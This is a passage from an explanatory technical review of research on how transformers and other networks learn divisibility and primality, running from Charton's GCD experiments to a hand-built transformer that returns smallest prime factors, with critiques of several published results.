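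Removing memorised material from a trained model gives an equally ambiguous result for arithmetic. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) edited the weights of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to suppress text it could recite word for word. Recitation fell to between 3% and 16% of its original level. Scores on logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106% of the original, but scores on arithmetic-heavy tests fell to between 66% and 74%. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The paper suggests that the model may have memorised its arithmetic, or that exact calculation may depend on weights with uses as narrow as those that store memorised text.

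Exposure also affects whether a model represents a fact linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's hidden state for the subject to its hidden state for the answer, then checked whether edits based on that map changed the model's answer as intended. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers occurred together in the pretraining data, and at 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone. The maps worked almost perfectly once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo's 1-billion-parameter model.

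If primality worked like these relations, a number would typically need to appear alongside the word "prime" a thousand times or more in the training data before a linear map could reliably recover whether it is prime. The number 17 surely appears that often, while 123,457 very probably doesn't. A linear probe's success on obscure six-digit numbers would then be hard to explain by memorised statements alone. The comparison is loose, though, because the thresholds are averages for relations with many possible answers, and primality has only two.

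## Small transformers trained on common divisors

A transformer trained from scratch on freshly generated numbers has never seen a list of primes or a page about a famous number, so it shows more clearly what transformers learn from digits alone. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to output the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers, the largest whole number that divides both. For example, the GCD of 8 and 12 is 4.

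Finding common divisors is a different task from testing primality, but both depend on divisibility. A model that answers 7 for two multiples of 7 must have some way of recognising multiples of 7, which would also be enough to tell that 123,487, a multiple of 7, isn't prime.

### Thirteen divisors out of a hundred

Charton drew both integers at random from 1 to a million and wrote them in some base B, with one token per digit. His standard model had four layers and trained on new pairs throughout, in rounds of 300,000 that he calls epochs. With a trillion possible pairs, very few test pairs could have occurred in training, so memorizing pairs would not have helped.

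He scored the models in two ways. The first was accuracy on 100,000 random pairs. Two random integers have GCD k with probability about 6/(π²k²), so 61% of these pairs have a GCD of 1 and only 1.2% have a GCD of 7. The second was the number of GCDs from 1 to 100 that a model got right, tested on about 1,000 pairs for each GCD.

In base 10, the best model answered 84.7% of the random pairs correctly, but it got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. All of these are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of ten.

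Charton found that three rules predict nearly everything the model outputs:

- It gives the same answer to almost all pairs that have the same GCD.
- Its correct answers are products of primes that divide the base.
- For any other GCD, it answers with the largest number on its correct list that divides the true GCD.

The base-10 model therefore answered 1 when the true answer was 7 or 21, 2 when it was 14, and 5 when it was 15.

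The rules also account for the score. Adding up 6/(π²k²) over all products of 2s and 5s gives 84.4%, close to the measured 84.7%. A model that always output 1 would score 61%. Charton's appendix gives a theoretical value of 88.6%, but its formula for bases with several prime factors appears to be wrong. In base 15, the formula gives 80.3% and the direct sum gives 71.2%, while the model scored 71.7%.

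The model never learned to recognize 3 as a common divisor, even though adding up the digits would have been enough. It still predicted only 13 GCD values correctly after 700 epochs, or 210 million pairs. BERT had the same trouble with remainders modulo 3. The base-10 model had in effect learned the last-digit half of the digit rule, along with similar checks for higher powers of 2 and 5. Charton tried networks from about 300,000 parameters to more than 700 million, but accuracy in base 10 stayed between 83% and 85%.

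### One pair in four bases

The numbers 100,002 and 123,501 have a GCD of 21. The table shows the last digit of each number in four bases, the answer Charton's rules give for the pair, and how well the model trained in each base did overall. A digit ranges from 0 to 29 in base 30 and from 0 to 419 in base 420.

| Base | Last digits | Answer for the pair | Random pairs correct | GCDs correct, out of 100 |
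|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2 × 5) | 2 and 1 | 1 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 (2 × 3 × 5) | 12 and 21 | 3 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 (prime) | 27 and 28 | 1 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 (2² × 3 × 5 × 7) | 42 and 21 | 21 | 96.8% | 38 |

Every row shows the same two numbers, but the information in their last digits depends on the base. In base 30 both last digits are multiples of 3, and in base 420 both are multiples of 21. Because 31 is prime, the last digits in base 31 reveal nothing about the numbers' common divisors, and the model did no better in that base than if it had answered 1 every time.

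The base-30 model scored almost 95% on pairs it had never seen, yet it answered 1 whenever the GCD was 7, 11 or 13. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark while failing every case of a certain kind, and the same can happen in a primality test with random composites.

*Int2Int* (2025), a guide to software for experiments of this kind, repeats the GCD task in base 1000 and reports 84.6% accuracy. The model again almost always gets the GCD right when it is a product of the base's divisors.

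### Small primes learned late and abruptly

In large bases, the last-digit shortcut was only the first stage. Charton's base-1000 model is the closest to current language models, because each of its tokens covers three decimal digits. Llama 3.1 8B's tokenizer splits six-digit numbers the same way.

After 84 epochs, this model correctly predicted the same 13 GCDs as the base-10 model. Its training error stayed flat for the next 100 epochs. Then its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193. By epoch 220 it had also learned multiples of 3 such as 6 and 15, for a total of 22 correct GCDs.

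Researchers call a sudden improvement after a long plateau *grokking*. The term originally described this in networks that had already memorised a small training set, which can't have happened here because the pairs were always new.

Training followed the same course in other large bases. In base 2023, which is 7 × 17², the model learned the divisor 3 at epoch 101, 2 at epoch 205 and 4 at epoch 599, and its accuracy on random pairs rose from 63% to 91%. In base 625, it took 5 epochs to learn the powers of 5 but more than 600 to recognise even numbers.

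Digit arithmetic may explain some of the unexpected results. When Charton made large GCDs more common in the training data, the base-30 model learned 29 and 31 but not 7, which he calls counter-intuitive. Because 29 and 31 are one less and one more than the base, both have simple divisibility tests. A number written in base 30 leaves the same remainder as its digit sum when divided by 29, and the same remainder as its alternating digit sum (adding and subtracting digits in turn from the right) when divided by 31. These tests correspond to the ones for 9 and 11 in base 10. Such tests can't explain everything the models learned, because the base-10,000 model learned 7 and 13, which have no such test in that base.

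### More small numbers in the training data

When integers are drawn uniformly from 1 to a million, 90% of them have six digits, and pairs like 6 and 9 almost never appear in training. Charton next drew the training integers log-uniformly, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, and kept the test pairs the same.

The base-10 model then got 48 GCDs right instead of 13. It learned GCDs of 1, 2, 4 and 5 within the first three epochs. By epoch 25 it had added 3 and 8, and by epoch 220 it also recognised 7 and 9. Learning 11 took it until about epoch 750. By the rules, its answer for 100,002 and 123,501 would have changed from 1 to 3 and then to the correct 21. The shortcut was therefore not permanent, even in base 10 with the same architecture.

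Charton's best results under the three rules came from making large GCDs more common in the training data as well. The base-10 model correctly predicted 65 of the GCDs from 1 to 100. Several models with bases of 1000 or more predicted 91, missing only the primes from 59 to 97.

He calls the method a *sieve*. The model first sorts pairs by the divisors that the last digits reveal. Each time it learns a new prime, it splits every existing group into multiples and non-multiples of that prime. This kind of partial computation would help with primality, but it would have to go much further, because trial division of numbers below a million needs the primes up to 997. A model that reliably detected every prime factor up to 53 would still score only about 84% on a digit-matched set near a million.

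Charton also trained base-10 models on data in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. Accuracy on random pairs then varied widely, in one case falling from 81% to 6% between consecutive epochs, while the number of GCDs predicted correctly stayed at 14. The model was still grouping pairs by their factors of 2 and 5, but it had switched its answer for the largest group from 1 to 11 or 19. This is relevant to the dispute about GPT-4 because the apparent collapse was again only a change in the default answer.

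Repeating training examples also helps. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) returned to the base-1000 task with evenly drawn integers and trained each model on about a billion pairs, counting repeats. Models trained on nearly every pair only once got 27 GCDs right on average, while those trained on 25 million pairs about 42 times each got 62. The test pairs were random, so the gain was in general divisibility rather than recall, which is another reason not to treat an effect of exposure as proof of memorization.

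### Remainders that no single digit reveals

The GCD results might be specific to that task. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained models in every base from 2 to 57 on another task, based on the Collatz rule, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2. The models had to predict the result of a "long step", which starts from an odd number, applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves until it is odd again. The number of repetitions depends on the starting number's remainders modulo powers of 2.

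After 300 million examples, the models using bases 24 and 32 were right 99.7% of the time, while the base-11 model was right 37% of the time and the base-3 model 25%. The base-11 model was right on at least 96% of inputs that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 modulo 16, and on less than 1% of all other inputs.

The 25% accuracy in base 3 need not mean that the model checked any remainders. A model that always computed (3n + 1)/4 would reach the same accuracy, because it would be right exactly when n leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 8. But numbers that leave 11 modulo 16 need a different formula, so the base-11 model must have distinguished at least remainders 1 and 3 modulo 4, which in base 11 depends on every digit.

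Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, measured how much training data models need in each base to learn a single Collatz step, which takes an odd number n to 3n + 1. To reach 90% accuracy on new numbers, models needed about 400 training integers in base 6 but about 6,000 in base 8. Base 6 needed less because, in bases divisible by 3, the carry out of each position depends only on the digit in that position. Replacing 3n + 1 with 5n + 1 made bases 10 and 20 the easy ones. With enough data, models reached essentially full accuracy in every base.

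Her paper also includes a control for probing experiments. A linear probe read n mod 16 perfectly from a trained base-8 model. It did equally well on an untrained network with random weights and on the raw digits, because the last two base-8 digits determine that remainder. The trained network did better only on properties that combine several digits, such as the first digit of the answer (99.5%, against 85.2% for the random network and 60.7% for the raw digits).

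In base ten, the same must apply to remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. A probe for primality also needs this control because a linear classifier given only the raw digits could apply the last-digit test.

In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained models to compute the remainder when a power a^b is divided by a number c up to 100. Between epochs 1725 and 1750, accuracy for c = 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose together from about 20% to 100%, which suggests that the model had learned something common to all multiples of 23. The researchers also plotted the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 100 to look for primality. Primes and composites did not form clearly separate clusters before or after the jump in accuracy, but the plots showed only two or three dimensions of each vector, so a linear probe might still have separated the primes from the composites.

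### Giving a network the remainders

If the difficulty lies in computing remainders from digits, it should largely disappear when the input already contains the remainder. Wu and colleagues tested this with the same integers below 2^32 that they had given to BERT. Simple networks learned remainders modulo 3 perfectly from base-3 digits, where the last digit is the remainder. Automated machine-learning services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft failed on the raw numbers but reached 100% once the input included the digit sum.

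The researchers then replaced the digits with two waves that repeat every three integers. Ordinary linear regression found the formula

n mod 3 = 1 − 0.577 sin(2πn/3) − cos(2πn/3),

which gives 0, 1 and 2 for n = 0, 1 and 2 and then repeats. It needed only 150 integers for fitting and was right on all 50 test integers. Three pairs of waves with periods based on 7 did the same for remainders modulo 7. Without the cosine, the formula for 3 fell to 32%, no better than guessing.

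A wave with period 7 has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7, so computing the wave already does the division and leaves little for the regression to learn. The researchers also had to choose the period themselves. The experiment shows that remainders are easy to use once they are available, but it doesn't show that a network would find them.

*Prime Fourier Embeddings* (Hwang, Bae and Lee, 2026) uses the same idea to represent numbers. For each prime p from 3 to 59, the representation of n contains cos(2πn/p) and sin(2πn/p), along with similar pairs for the powers of p up to p^6. For 123,487, which is divisible by 7, the pair with period 7 is (1, 0). For the prime 123,457, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, it is about (−0.22, −0.97). The two numbers differ in only one digit, but a classifier could easily separate them using this pair.

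The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder modulo p. After training, the researchers set all the features for one prime to zero and measured the loss of accuracy:

- Removing the features for the prime in the task cost 60 to 92 percentage points.
- Removing those for another prime usually made no measurable difference when the representation had up to eight primes, and cost 3 to 9 points when it had ten or more.
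- In a control that scrambled which features belonged to which prime, removing a block cost 10 to 55 points if it carried the task prime's label and 14 to 46 points if it didn't.

The control shows that the network relied on one prime at a time only when the input kept the primes apart. Results for composite moduli matched what the Chinese remainder theorem predicts. For sums modulo 21, for example, the network needed the features for both 3 and 7. Across ten such moduli, removing the features for a relevant prime lowered performance by 29 to 88 points, while removing those for an irrelevant prime had no detectable effect in 77% of the set-ups. Each set-up used a single random seed.

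Hwang and colleagues did not test primality, although the features they describe would be almost enough to determine it for small numbers. An odd number between 60 and 3,720 is prime exactly when none of the 16 primes from 3 to 59 divides it. Above that range, some composites, such as 61 × 61 = 3,721, also have none of these divisors.

*Numbers Already Carry Their Own Embeddings* (Bae and Lee, 2026) used an earlier version of the representation, based on each number's digits in several prime bases. This version raised accuracy on one advanced combinatorics problem from 53% to 100%, but the paper doesn't test divisibility. Networks can sometimes learn such structure without being given it. In *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026), each number was a single token with no digits, and models trained on multiplication modulo 42 or 45 still grouped the numbers by their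 remainders modulo the divisors of 42 or 45.

### From trained-to-order networks to language models

The networks trained from scratch on these arithmetic tasks had no natural text in their training data. Charton's models were trained on up to hundreds of millions of number pairs, each labeled with the correct answer. Language models are trained on text where numbers appear in prices, dates and addresses, rarely with any statement of what divides them. The experiments therefore show which divisibility facts are easy to learn from digits, but not which ones a pretrained model has learned.

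The comparison doesn't clearly favour either side. In Cacioli's count of web documents, the mix of small and large numbers is much closer to Charton's log-uniform data than to his even sampling, and small numbers recur constantly. Charton's models learned to use more than the last digit under those conditions. But ordinary next-word prediction rewards a model less directly than the GCD task does for knowing that 7 divides 123,487.

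Wu and colleagues asked several pretrained models to explain how to test for divisibility by each prime up to 31. GPT-J, LLaMA-7B and Falcon-40B gave inadequate answers from 7 onwards. The 2023 version of ChatGPT did better, but from 23 onwards it just recommended computing the remainder. Stating a test is different from applying one in a forward pass, so these answers don't show what the models' hidden states contain.

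## Networks trained to recognise primes and related numbers

Charton's networks learned to find common divisors, which is only part of recognising primes. Other researchers have trained models directly on primality or closely related functions. A high score in such an experiment means little unless it beats the simplest alternative, testing a few small divisors. Only the last of the four main experiments beats this baseline, and only in a limited sense.

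### Decision trees on binary numbers

Kolpakov and Rocke (2024), in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*, used XGBoost, a program that builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input and is built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The inputs were all the 18-bit numbers (up to 262,143) or all the 24-bit numbers (up to about 16.8 million), written in binary. Kolpakov and Rocke trained the trees on 80% of the numbers and tested them on the other 20%.

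The published results give each outcome as a share of all numbers. On 24-bit numbers, the trees correctly accepted primes making up 2.2% of the total and missed primes making up 4.2%, so their *recall*, the share of primes they accepted, was 2.2/(2.2 + 4.2), or about 35%. They also accepted composites making up 30.0% of the total, so their *precision*, the share of accepted numbers that were prime, was 2.2/(2.2 + 30.0), or about 7%. The table compares the trees with two simple rules.

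| | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 bits: decision trees | 34% | 9.8% | 52% |
| 18 bits: accept every odd number | 100% | 17.5% | 77% |
| 18 bits: accept odd numbers except multiples of 3, 5 and 7 | 100% | 38% | 92% |
| 24 bits: decision trees | 35% | 6.9% | 51% |
| 24 bits: accept every odd number | 100% | 12.8% | 77% |
| 24 bits: accept odd numbers except multiples of 3, 5 and 7 | 100% | 28% | 91% |

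(The rules miss at most the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7.)

Picking numbers at random would give a precision of 8.8% on 18-bit numbers and 6.4% on 24-bit numbers, so the trees barely beat chance. This is strange, because their inputs included the last binary digit, which shows whether a number is odd. A single test of that digit would have nearly doubled their precision. If the trees selected at random among the odd numbers, the 18-bit results imply that they also classified about 27% of the even numbers as prime. A fault in the set-up or in the published table seems more likely than a failure to learn something so simple.

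Kolpakov and Rocke conclude that the true positive rate (recall) falls as numbers grow. They appear to have measured true positives as a share of all numbers, which fell from 3.0% to 2.2%. That share would fall even for a perfect classifier, from 8.8% to 6.4%, because primes become rarer. Recall, which is the share of primes correctly identified, rose slightly. Kakkar (2026), in *Neural Prime Sieves*, repeats the 2.2% as a true positive rate.

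### The argument that primes cannot be learned

Kolpakov and Rocke had expected the trees to fail, for theoretical reasons. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string is *algorithmically random* if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Kolpakov and Rocke represent the primes up to N as a string of N bits, with a 1 at position k if k is prime and a 0 otherwise. Their argument has three steps:

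- Each prime up to N carries about ln N units of information.
- The primes are independent of one another, so their information adds up.
- There are about N/ln N primes, so the total is about N. The string is therefore incompressible, and a learner can find no pattern in it.

The conclusion is false, because a very short program can print the string by going through the numbers in order and trying every possible divisor of each. The string for all 24-bit numbers has 16.8 million bits, but the program needs only about 24 extra bits to specify where to stop.

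The independence assumption is much of the problem. For example, two neighbouring numbers above 3 are never both prime, because one of them is even. But the string would be compressible even if its digits were independent. If the 1s occupied a random 6.4% of the positions, a good compression program could shrink it to about a third of its length.

Kolpakov and Rocke concede that independence "does not seem to fully hold", since a program can list the primes. They estimate the complexity of the primes up to 2^N at about N − log₂ N bits, and treat the primes as nearly incompressible because this is close to N. But the string for those primes has 2^N bits, so by their own estimate it is extremely compressible. Their earlier paper, *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023), used a version of the same argument to conclude that machine learning cannot approximate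 any formula for primes.

A short program can test whether a number is prime, but that doesn't show that a network can learn to do the same. Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its errors, and those steps may never lead to such a program. Whether they do depends on the learning method and the input format, and the randomness of the primes doesn't settle it.

### A network that recognised 99% of primes

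Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, reported a far better result. They trained a network on the integers below one million and tested it on integers between one million and three million. It correctly classified 99.9% of the primes and 79.0% of the composites.

Lee and Kim's input format accounts for the score. They represented each number by marking one cell in a 150 × 150 × 150 cube. The first coordinate is the number's remainder modulo 150, which shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number, because 150 is 2 × 3 × 5². Together, the first and second coordinates give the remainder modulo 22,500 (150²). Since 22,500 has the same prime factors as 150, this remainder gives no information about divisibility by 7. The third coordinate counts blocks of 22,500 numbers, and nearly all its values in the test range were absent from training.

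The digit rule amounts to testing for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, and it accepts 26.7% of all integers. Lee and Kim's published scores imply that 7.2% of their test numbers were prime and that their network accepted 26.7% of the test numbers, the same share as the rule accepts of all integers. The table compares the network with the rule, assuming that 7.2% of the numbers tested are prime.

| | Primes accepted | Composites rejected | Precision |
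|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim's network | 99.9% | 79.0% | 27.0% |
| Digit rule | 100% | 79.0% | 27.0% |
| Digit rule plus division by 7 | 100% | 83.1% | 31.5% |

The network's errors also fit the digit rule. It accepted 71% of composites with two prime factors, 30% of those with three, 8% of those with four and 1.5% of those with five. The more prime factors a number has, the more likely it is that one of them is 2, 3 or 5.

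Lee and Kim argue that the network was not using a sieve, which finds primes by crossing out the multiples of each prime. It did about as well when they left out all numbers below 10,000, and only slightly worse when they trained it on numbers below 100,000. Every composite below 100,000 has a prime factor no larger than 316, but identifying all the composites in the test range requires checking divisors up to 1,732. This is good evidence against a full sieve, but a sieve that removed only multiples of 2, 3 and 5 would produce the same results.

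### Changing the weight on primes

Because so few integers are prime, a network can keep its training error low by labelling every number composite. Lee and Kim therefore weighted mistakes on primes more heavily than mistakes on composites. At a weight of 3, the network still labelled every number composite. At 5, it recognised some primes but also labelled some composites prime. At weights from 7 to 25, recall stayed at about 99% for primes and 79% for composites.

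A network that used only the digit rule would behave much the same. Below a million, about 29% of the numbers that pass the rule are prime. If a mistake on a prime counts w times as much as a mistake on a non-prime, the network should call these numbers prime once 0.29w exceeds 0.71, at a weight of about 2.4. Raising the weight further would change nothing, because numbers that fail the rule are almost never prime. The actual switch came at a somewhat higher weight, perhaps because the training was imperfect.

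The weight may therefore have changed the network's default answer without changing what it had learned about the numbers. On the test numbers, a network that always answered "composite" would have a plain accuracy of 93%, higher than the 81% of the network that had learned the digit rule. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly, since it would be 50% for the constant answer and was 89% for the trained network.

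Class imbalance also affects the results of Dodgson, Joedhitya and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learnability as a Measure of Order in Aperiodic Sequences*. They drew the integers in a spiral with the primes in white, hid 70% of the pixels, and trained image networks to restore them. Accuracy was 88% for numbers below 25 million and 90% for numbers between 400 and 500 million. They interpret the higher accuracy as a sign of more learnable order among larger primes, but an all-black picture would have scored 94% and 95%. Precision on primes was 24% and 19%, about what random guessing among the numbers that pass the digit rule would give.

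Kakkar trained a network on a different task, sorting known primes into families. Its inputs included each prime's remainders modulo the primes from 2 to 37 and its distance from the previous prime. Recall for *isolated primes*, which have no other prime two away, rose from 81% near 500 million to 98% near 10^16. Kakkar attributes the rise to a sharper decision boundary. But over the same range, recall for *twin primes*, which have another prime two away, fell from 94% to 53%. Every prime belongs to one of these two families, and the average of the two recalls fell from 88% to 76%. The network seems to have become more likely to label any prime "isolated" as the numbers grew.

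### The Möbius function

Some functions of a number's prime factors would help to identify primes. The *Möbius function*, μ(n), is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. If not, n is called *square-free*, and μ(n) is 1 when n has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. The prime 123,457 therefore gets −1. The composites 123,197 and 123,487 both get 1, because they have two and four prime factors.

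In *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) used Charton's code to train small transformers on the Möbius function. Some models had to output μ(n), and others μ²(n), which is 1 if n is square-free and 0 if it isn't. The numbers ranged up to 10^13, and the input was each number's remainders modulo the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541.

He chose remainders so that the network could not check whether 4, 9, 25 and other small squares divide n. A network that receives n itself can slowly learn to do this, which is enough to get μ²(n) right about 97% of the time. The remainder modulo 2, for example, shows whether n is even, but not whether 4 divides it.

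The models still learned a simpler shortcut. The table compares their best scores with those of rules that use very little of the input.

| | μ²(n): square-free or not | μ(n): −1, 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 60.8% | 39.2% |
| Best guess from whether n is even | 70.3% | 50.0% |
| Best guess from remainders modulo 2 and 3 | 70.3% | 51.5% |
| Transformer, remainders modulo 100 primes | 70.6% | 51.0% |

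Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, so only 41% of even numbers are square-free, compared with 81% of odd numbers. Calling odd numbers square-free and even numbers not square-free is therefore correct 70.3% of the time. A model that Lowry-Duda trained on just the remainders modulo 2 and 3 scored 70.1%. The full model scored 70.6% on a test of 20,000 numbers, so its small lead over the even-or-odd rule could be due to chance.

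Other tests suggest that the models used each remainder separately. They did no better than chance on μ²(n) when the input contained remainders modulo the second hundred primes, from 547 to 1,223. They also couldn't predict a number's remainder modulo 3 from its remainders modulo the other 99 primes, even though those remainders uniquely identify every number in the range.

None of the models could tell 1 from −1, which is also evidence that they hadn't learned to recognise primes. About 5.7% of the square-free numbers up to 10^13 are prime. A model that recognised primes could answer −1 for them and 1 for all other square-free numbers, and would be right about 56% of the time.

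Lowry-Duda didn't train a model on primality itself, but a high score would have been easy to get with these inputs. A rule that rejects any number with a zero among its 100 remainders would accept every prime above 541 and reject about 94% of composites.

### Predicting a function and computing it

Lowry-Duda says that much of the difficulty in understanding his models came from confusing predicting a function with computing it. *Computing* μ(n) means following a procedure that gives the correct value for every n. The obvious procedure starts by factoring n, and no known method is much faster. *Predicting* μ(n) means giving the value most likely to be correct, given the information available. Other mathematicians tended to suggest ways of computing μ(n) from the remainders, which obscured what the models were doing.

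Knowing whether n is even is only a first step towards factoring it, but it raises the accuracy of predicting μ²(n) by nearly ten percentage points.

The digit rule predicts whether a number is prime, while full trial division computes it. A model that divides only by 7, 11 and 13 does some of both, because it can compute that a number is composite but can only predict that one is prime.

Lowry-Duda describes small transformers as *one-sided oracles* because a model's success shows that its inputs contain information about the answer, while failure may mean either that the inputs lack that information or that the model is too small to extract it. He ends with a challenge to train a model that can tell μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1 more than 51% of the time, using only inputs that a computer can calculate quickly. At the sizes he tested, the result of a primality test would be enough, because such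 tests are fast and primes are still common. It would not be enough for much larger numbers, where primes are rarer.

Pozdnyakov (2026) proves in *On (not) learning the Möbius function* that several standard learning methods can't predict μ(n) even slightly better than always answering 0, unless they use an enormous amount of training or precision. The methods include a noisy form of gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, applied to fully connected networks. The input can be n's remainders modulo many primes or its digits in a prime base, and the training or precision needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of remainders or digits.

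The proof applies only to certain input encodings, and to methods whose results don't change when the encoding is rotated. A transformer that learns its own embeddings doesn't meet these conditions, although Pozdnyakov expects it to fail too. The result also doesn't extend to primality, which is easier to predict because the last digit provides some information.

Pozdnyakov proves a theorem about primes that helps explain why binary inputs are difficult. It concerns a simple kind of test, which checks whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. For long binary numbers, such a test gives almost no information about primality unless it uses the last digit alone. Divisibility by 3 requires a different kind of test, based on the alternating sum of the digits.

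### A transformer trained on factorization trees

In *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) represented each integer without its digits, as a tree showing the shape of its factorization. The tree has one branch for each different prime factor but doesn't show which primes they are. An exponent above 1 adds further branches, which come from factoring the exponent in the same way. A string of 1s and 0s records the tree's shape, with a 1 for each step up a branch and a 0 for each step down.

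| Number | Factorization | String |
|---|---|---|
| 123,457 | prime | 10 |
| 123,197 | 349 × 353 | 1010 |
| 123,487 | 7 × 13 × 23 × 59 | 10101010 |
| 12 | 2² × 3 | 110010 |

Breccia and colleagues took the architecture of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it from scratch on the sequence of strings for integers up to 10^11. Every prime has the string 10, so a number's own string would reveal whether it was prime. The network instead had to predict each string from the strings of the integers just before it. It read up to 1,024 tokens at a time and had no direct information about how large the integers were.

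The network predicted about 40% of the strings correctly. For comparison, the researchers trained a *hidden Markov model*, a simpler statistical model that moves between a limited number of internal states and produces a token from each. This model reproduced the overall frequencies of the strings well, but predicted fewer than 10% of them correctly.

For primes, the network's precision and recall were both about 30%, and the hidden Markov model's were far lower. Near 10^11, about 4% of integers are prime. Picking at random from the integers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 would give a precision of about 15%, and also excluding multiples of 7, 11 and 13 would raise it to 21%. Reaching 30% would require excluding the multiples of every prime up to 61. The network was therefore more precise than checking divisibility by a few small primes would be, but it missed about 70% of the primes.

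The network could have learned something like a sieve based on position. Multiples of 4 have recognisable trees and occur at every fourth place in the sequence, so they can be used to work out which of the following integers will be even. Multiples of 9 and 25 recur at longer intervals and could help identify multiples of 3 and 5 in the same way. This is only a possible explanation, because Breccia and colleagues have left the study of the network's internal representations to future work. Some of the precision could also come from how the text is divided into tokens. A token can end partway through a string, so some prompts may have included the beginning of the string the network had to predict.

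Its most common mistake was to confuse primes with other square-free numbers. It often predicted 1010, a product of two different primes, when the next integer was prime. When it predicted a prime, the next integer was often a square-free composite. Lowry-Duda's models also had some success at identifying square-free numbers but couldn't tell whether the number of prime factors was odd or even. Multiples of a square occur at regular intervals, while the number of prime factors follows no such simple cycle.

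Another test used the fact that four consecutive integers can't all be square-free, because one of them is always a multiple of 4. Breccia and colleagues replaced the end of real sequences with runs of square-free strings. The network assigned about as much probability to runs of up to three as to real sequences, but much less to longer runs. The hidden Markov model didn't show this drop. The researchers claim only that the network had picked up a statistical trace of the rule, which it could do by keeping track of where the multiples of 4 fall.

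The network's overall accuracy was also about the same on integers just above 10^13, 10^14 and 10^15, far beyond its training range. Reliance on small cycles would produce this result, because multiples of 4, 9 and 25 are as regular among large integers as among small ones. Full trial division would have needed many more divisors at those sizes.

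## A hand-built transformer that finds the smallest prime factor

None of the networks trained on primes and related functions showed signs of full trial division, but a transformer can do it in one forward pass if the numbers are small enough. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a network meant to return the smallest prime factor of every whole number from 2 to 99,999. A prime's smallest prime factor is itself, so the network also works as a primality test.

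The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write every weight of this network in code, and they prohibited any fitting to data. Claude could change the architecture and hard-code constants, including a list of small primes. It made 30 to 50 attempts per run and received the network's score on 200 examples after each one.

### From digits to a factor

The network reads a number as five separate digits and writes its answer the same way. Given 03127, it should write 00053, because 3,127 is 53 × 59. The network has two blocks, each with an attention step and an MLP. The attention step combines information from different tokens. The MLP is a set of units that each compute a weighted sum and apply a simple function to it.

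Two numbers from the range used in the 2023 tests of GPT-4, the prime 17,077 and the composite 17,057 (37 × 461), show the steps:

1. The first attention step turns the digits into a single quantity, n. It averages them with weights of 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, each divided by 11,111, and the network then multiplies the average by 11,111. For 17,077, the average is about 1.537 and the product is 17,077.
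2. The first MLP has one unit for each of the 65 primes up to 316, which is the square root of 99,999, rounded down. The unit for the prime p computes u = n/p and outputs 1 + 10,000 × (cos 2πu − 1), or 0 if that is negative. For 17,057, the unit for 37 computes exactly 461 and outputs 1. For 17,077, it computes about 461.54 and outputs 0, as do the other 64 units.
3. A subtraction keeps only the smallest prime found. It doubles each unit's output, takes away the running total up to and including that prime, and discards anything that isn't positive.
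4. The second block writes the factor's digits, here 00037. If every unit output 0, n is prime and the block copies the input, here 17077.

The formula in the second step works because the cosine equals 1 only when u is a whole number. If n is not a multiple of p, n/p is at least 1/p away from the nearest whole number. The margin is smallest for the largest prime, 313, where the formula gives about −1.01 and the unit outputs 0.

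The first digit of the answer shows whether a five-digit number is prime, so one forward pass is enough to test primality. A composite's smallest prime factor has at most three digits, so its answer starts with 0, while a prime's answer starts with the prime's own first digit.

The composite 123,487 has six digits, one more than the published network can handle. Extending the network to six digits would require a sixth digit weight and five more units, for the primes from 317 to 349. The units for 7, 13, 23 and 59 would each output 1, and the subtraction would change those outputs to 1, 0, −1 and −2, leaving only the output for 7 positive. For the prime 123,457, all 70 units would output 0.

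This network works entirely as the computation explanation describes. It stores 65 primes and uses them to recognise all 9,592 primes below 100,000. It handles a factor of 313 the same way as a factor of 2, so any errors should not follow the digit rule.

### How well the tests support the design

Both runs on this task scored 100% on 2,000 numbers that Claude had not seen during the search. In a description based on the code, Claude wrote that the network should be right for every number up to 99,999. Mehta and colleagues warn that a perfect score on their tests does not guarantee correct answers on all inputs.

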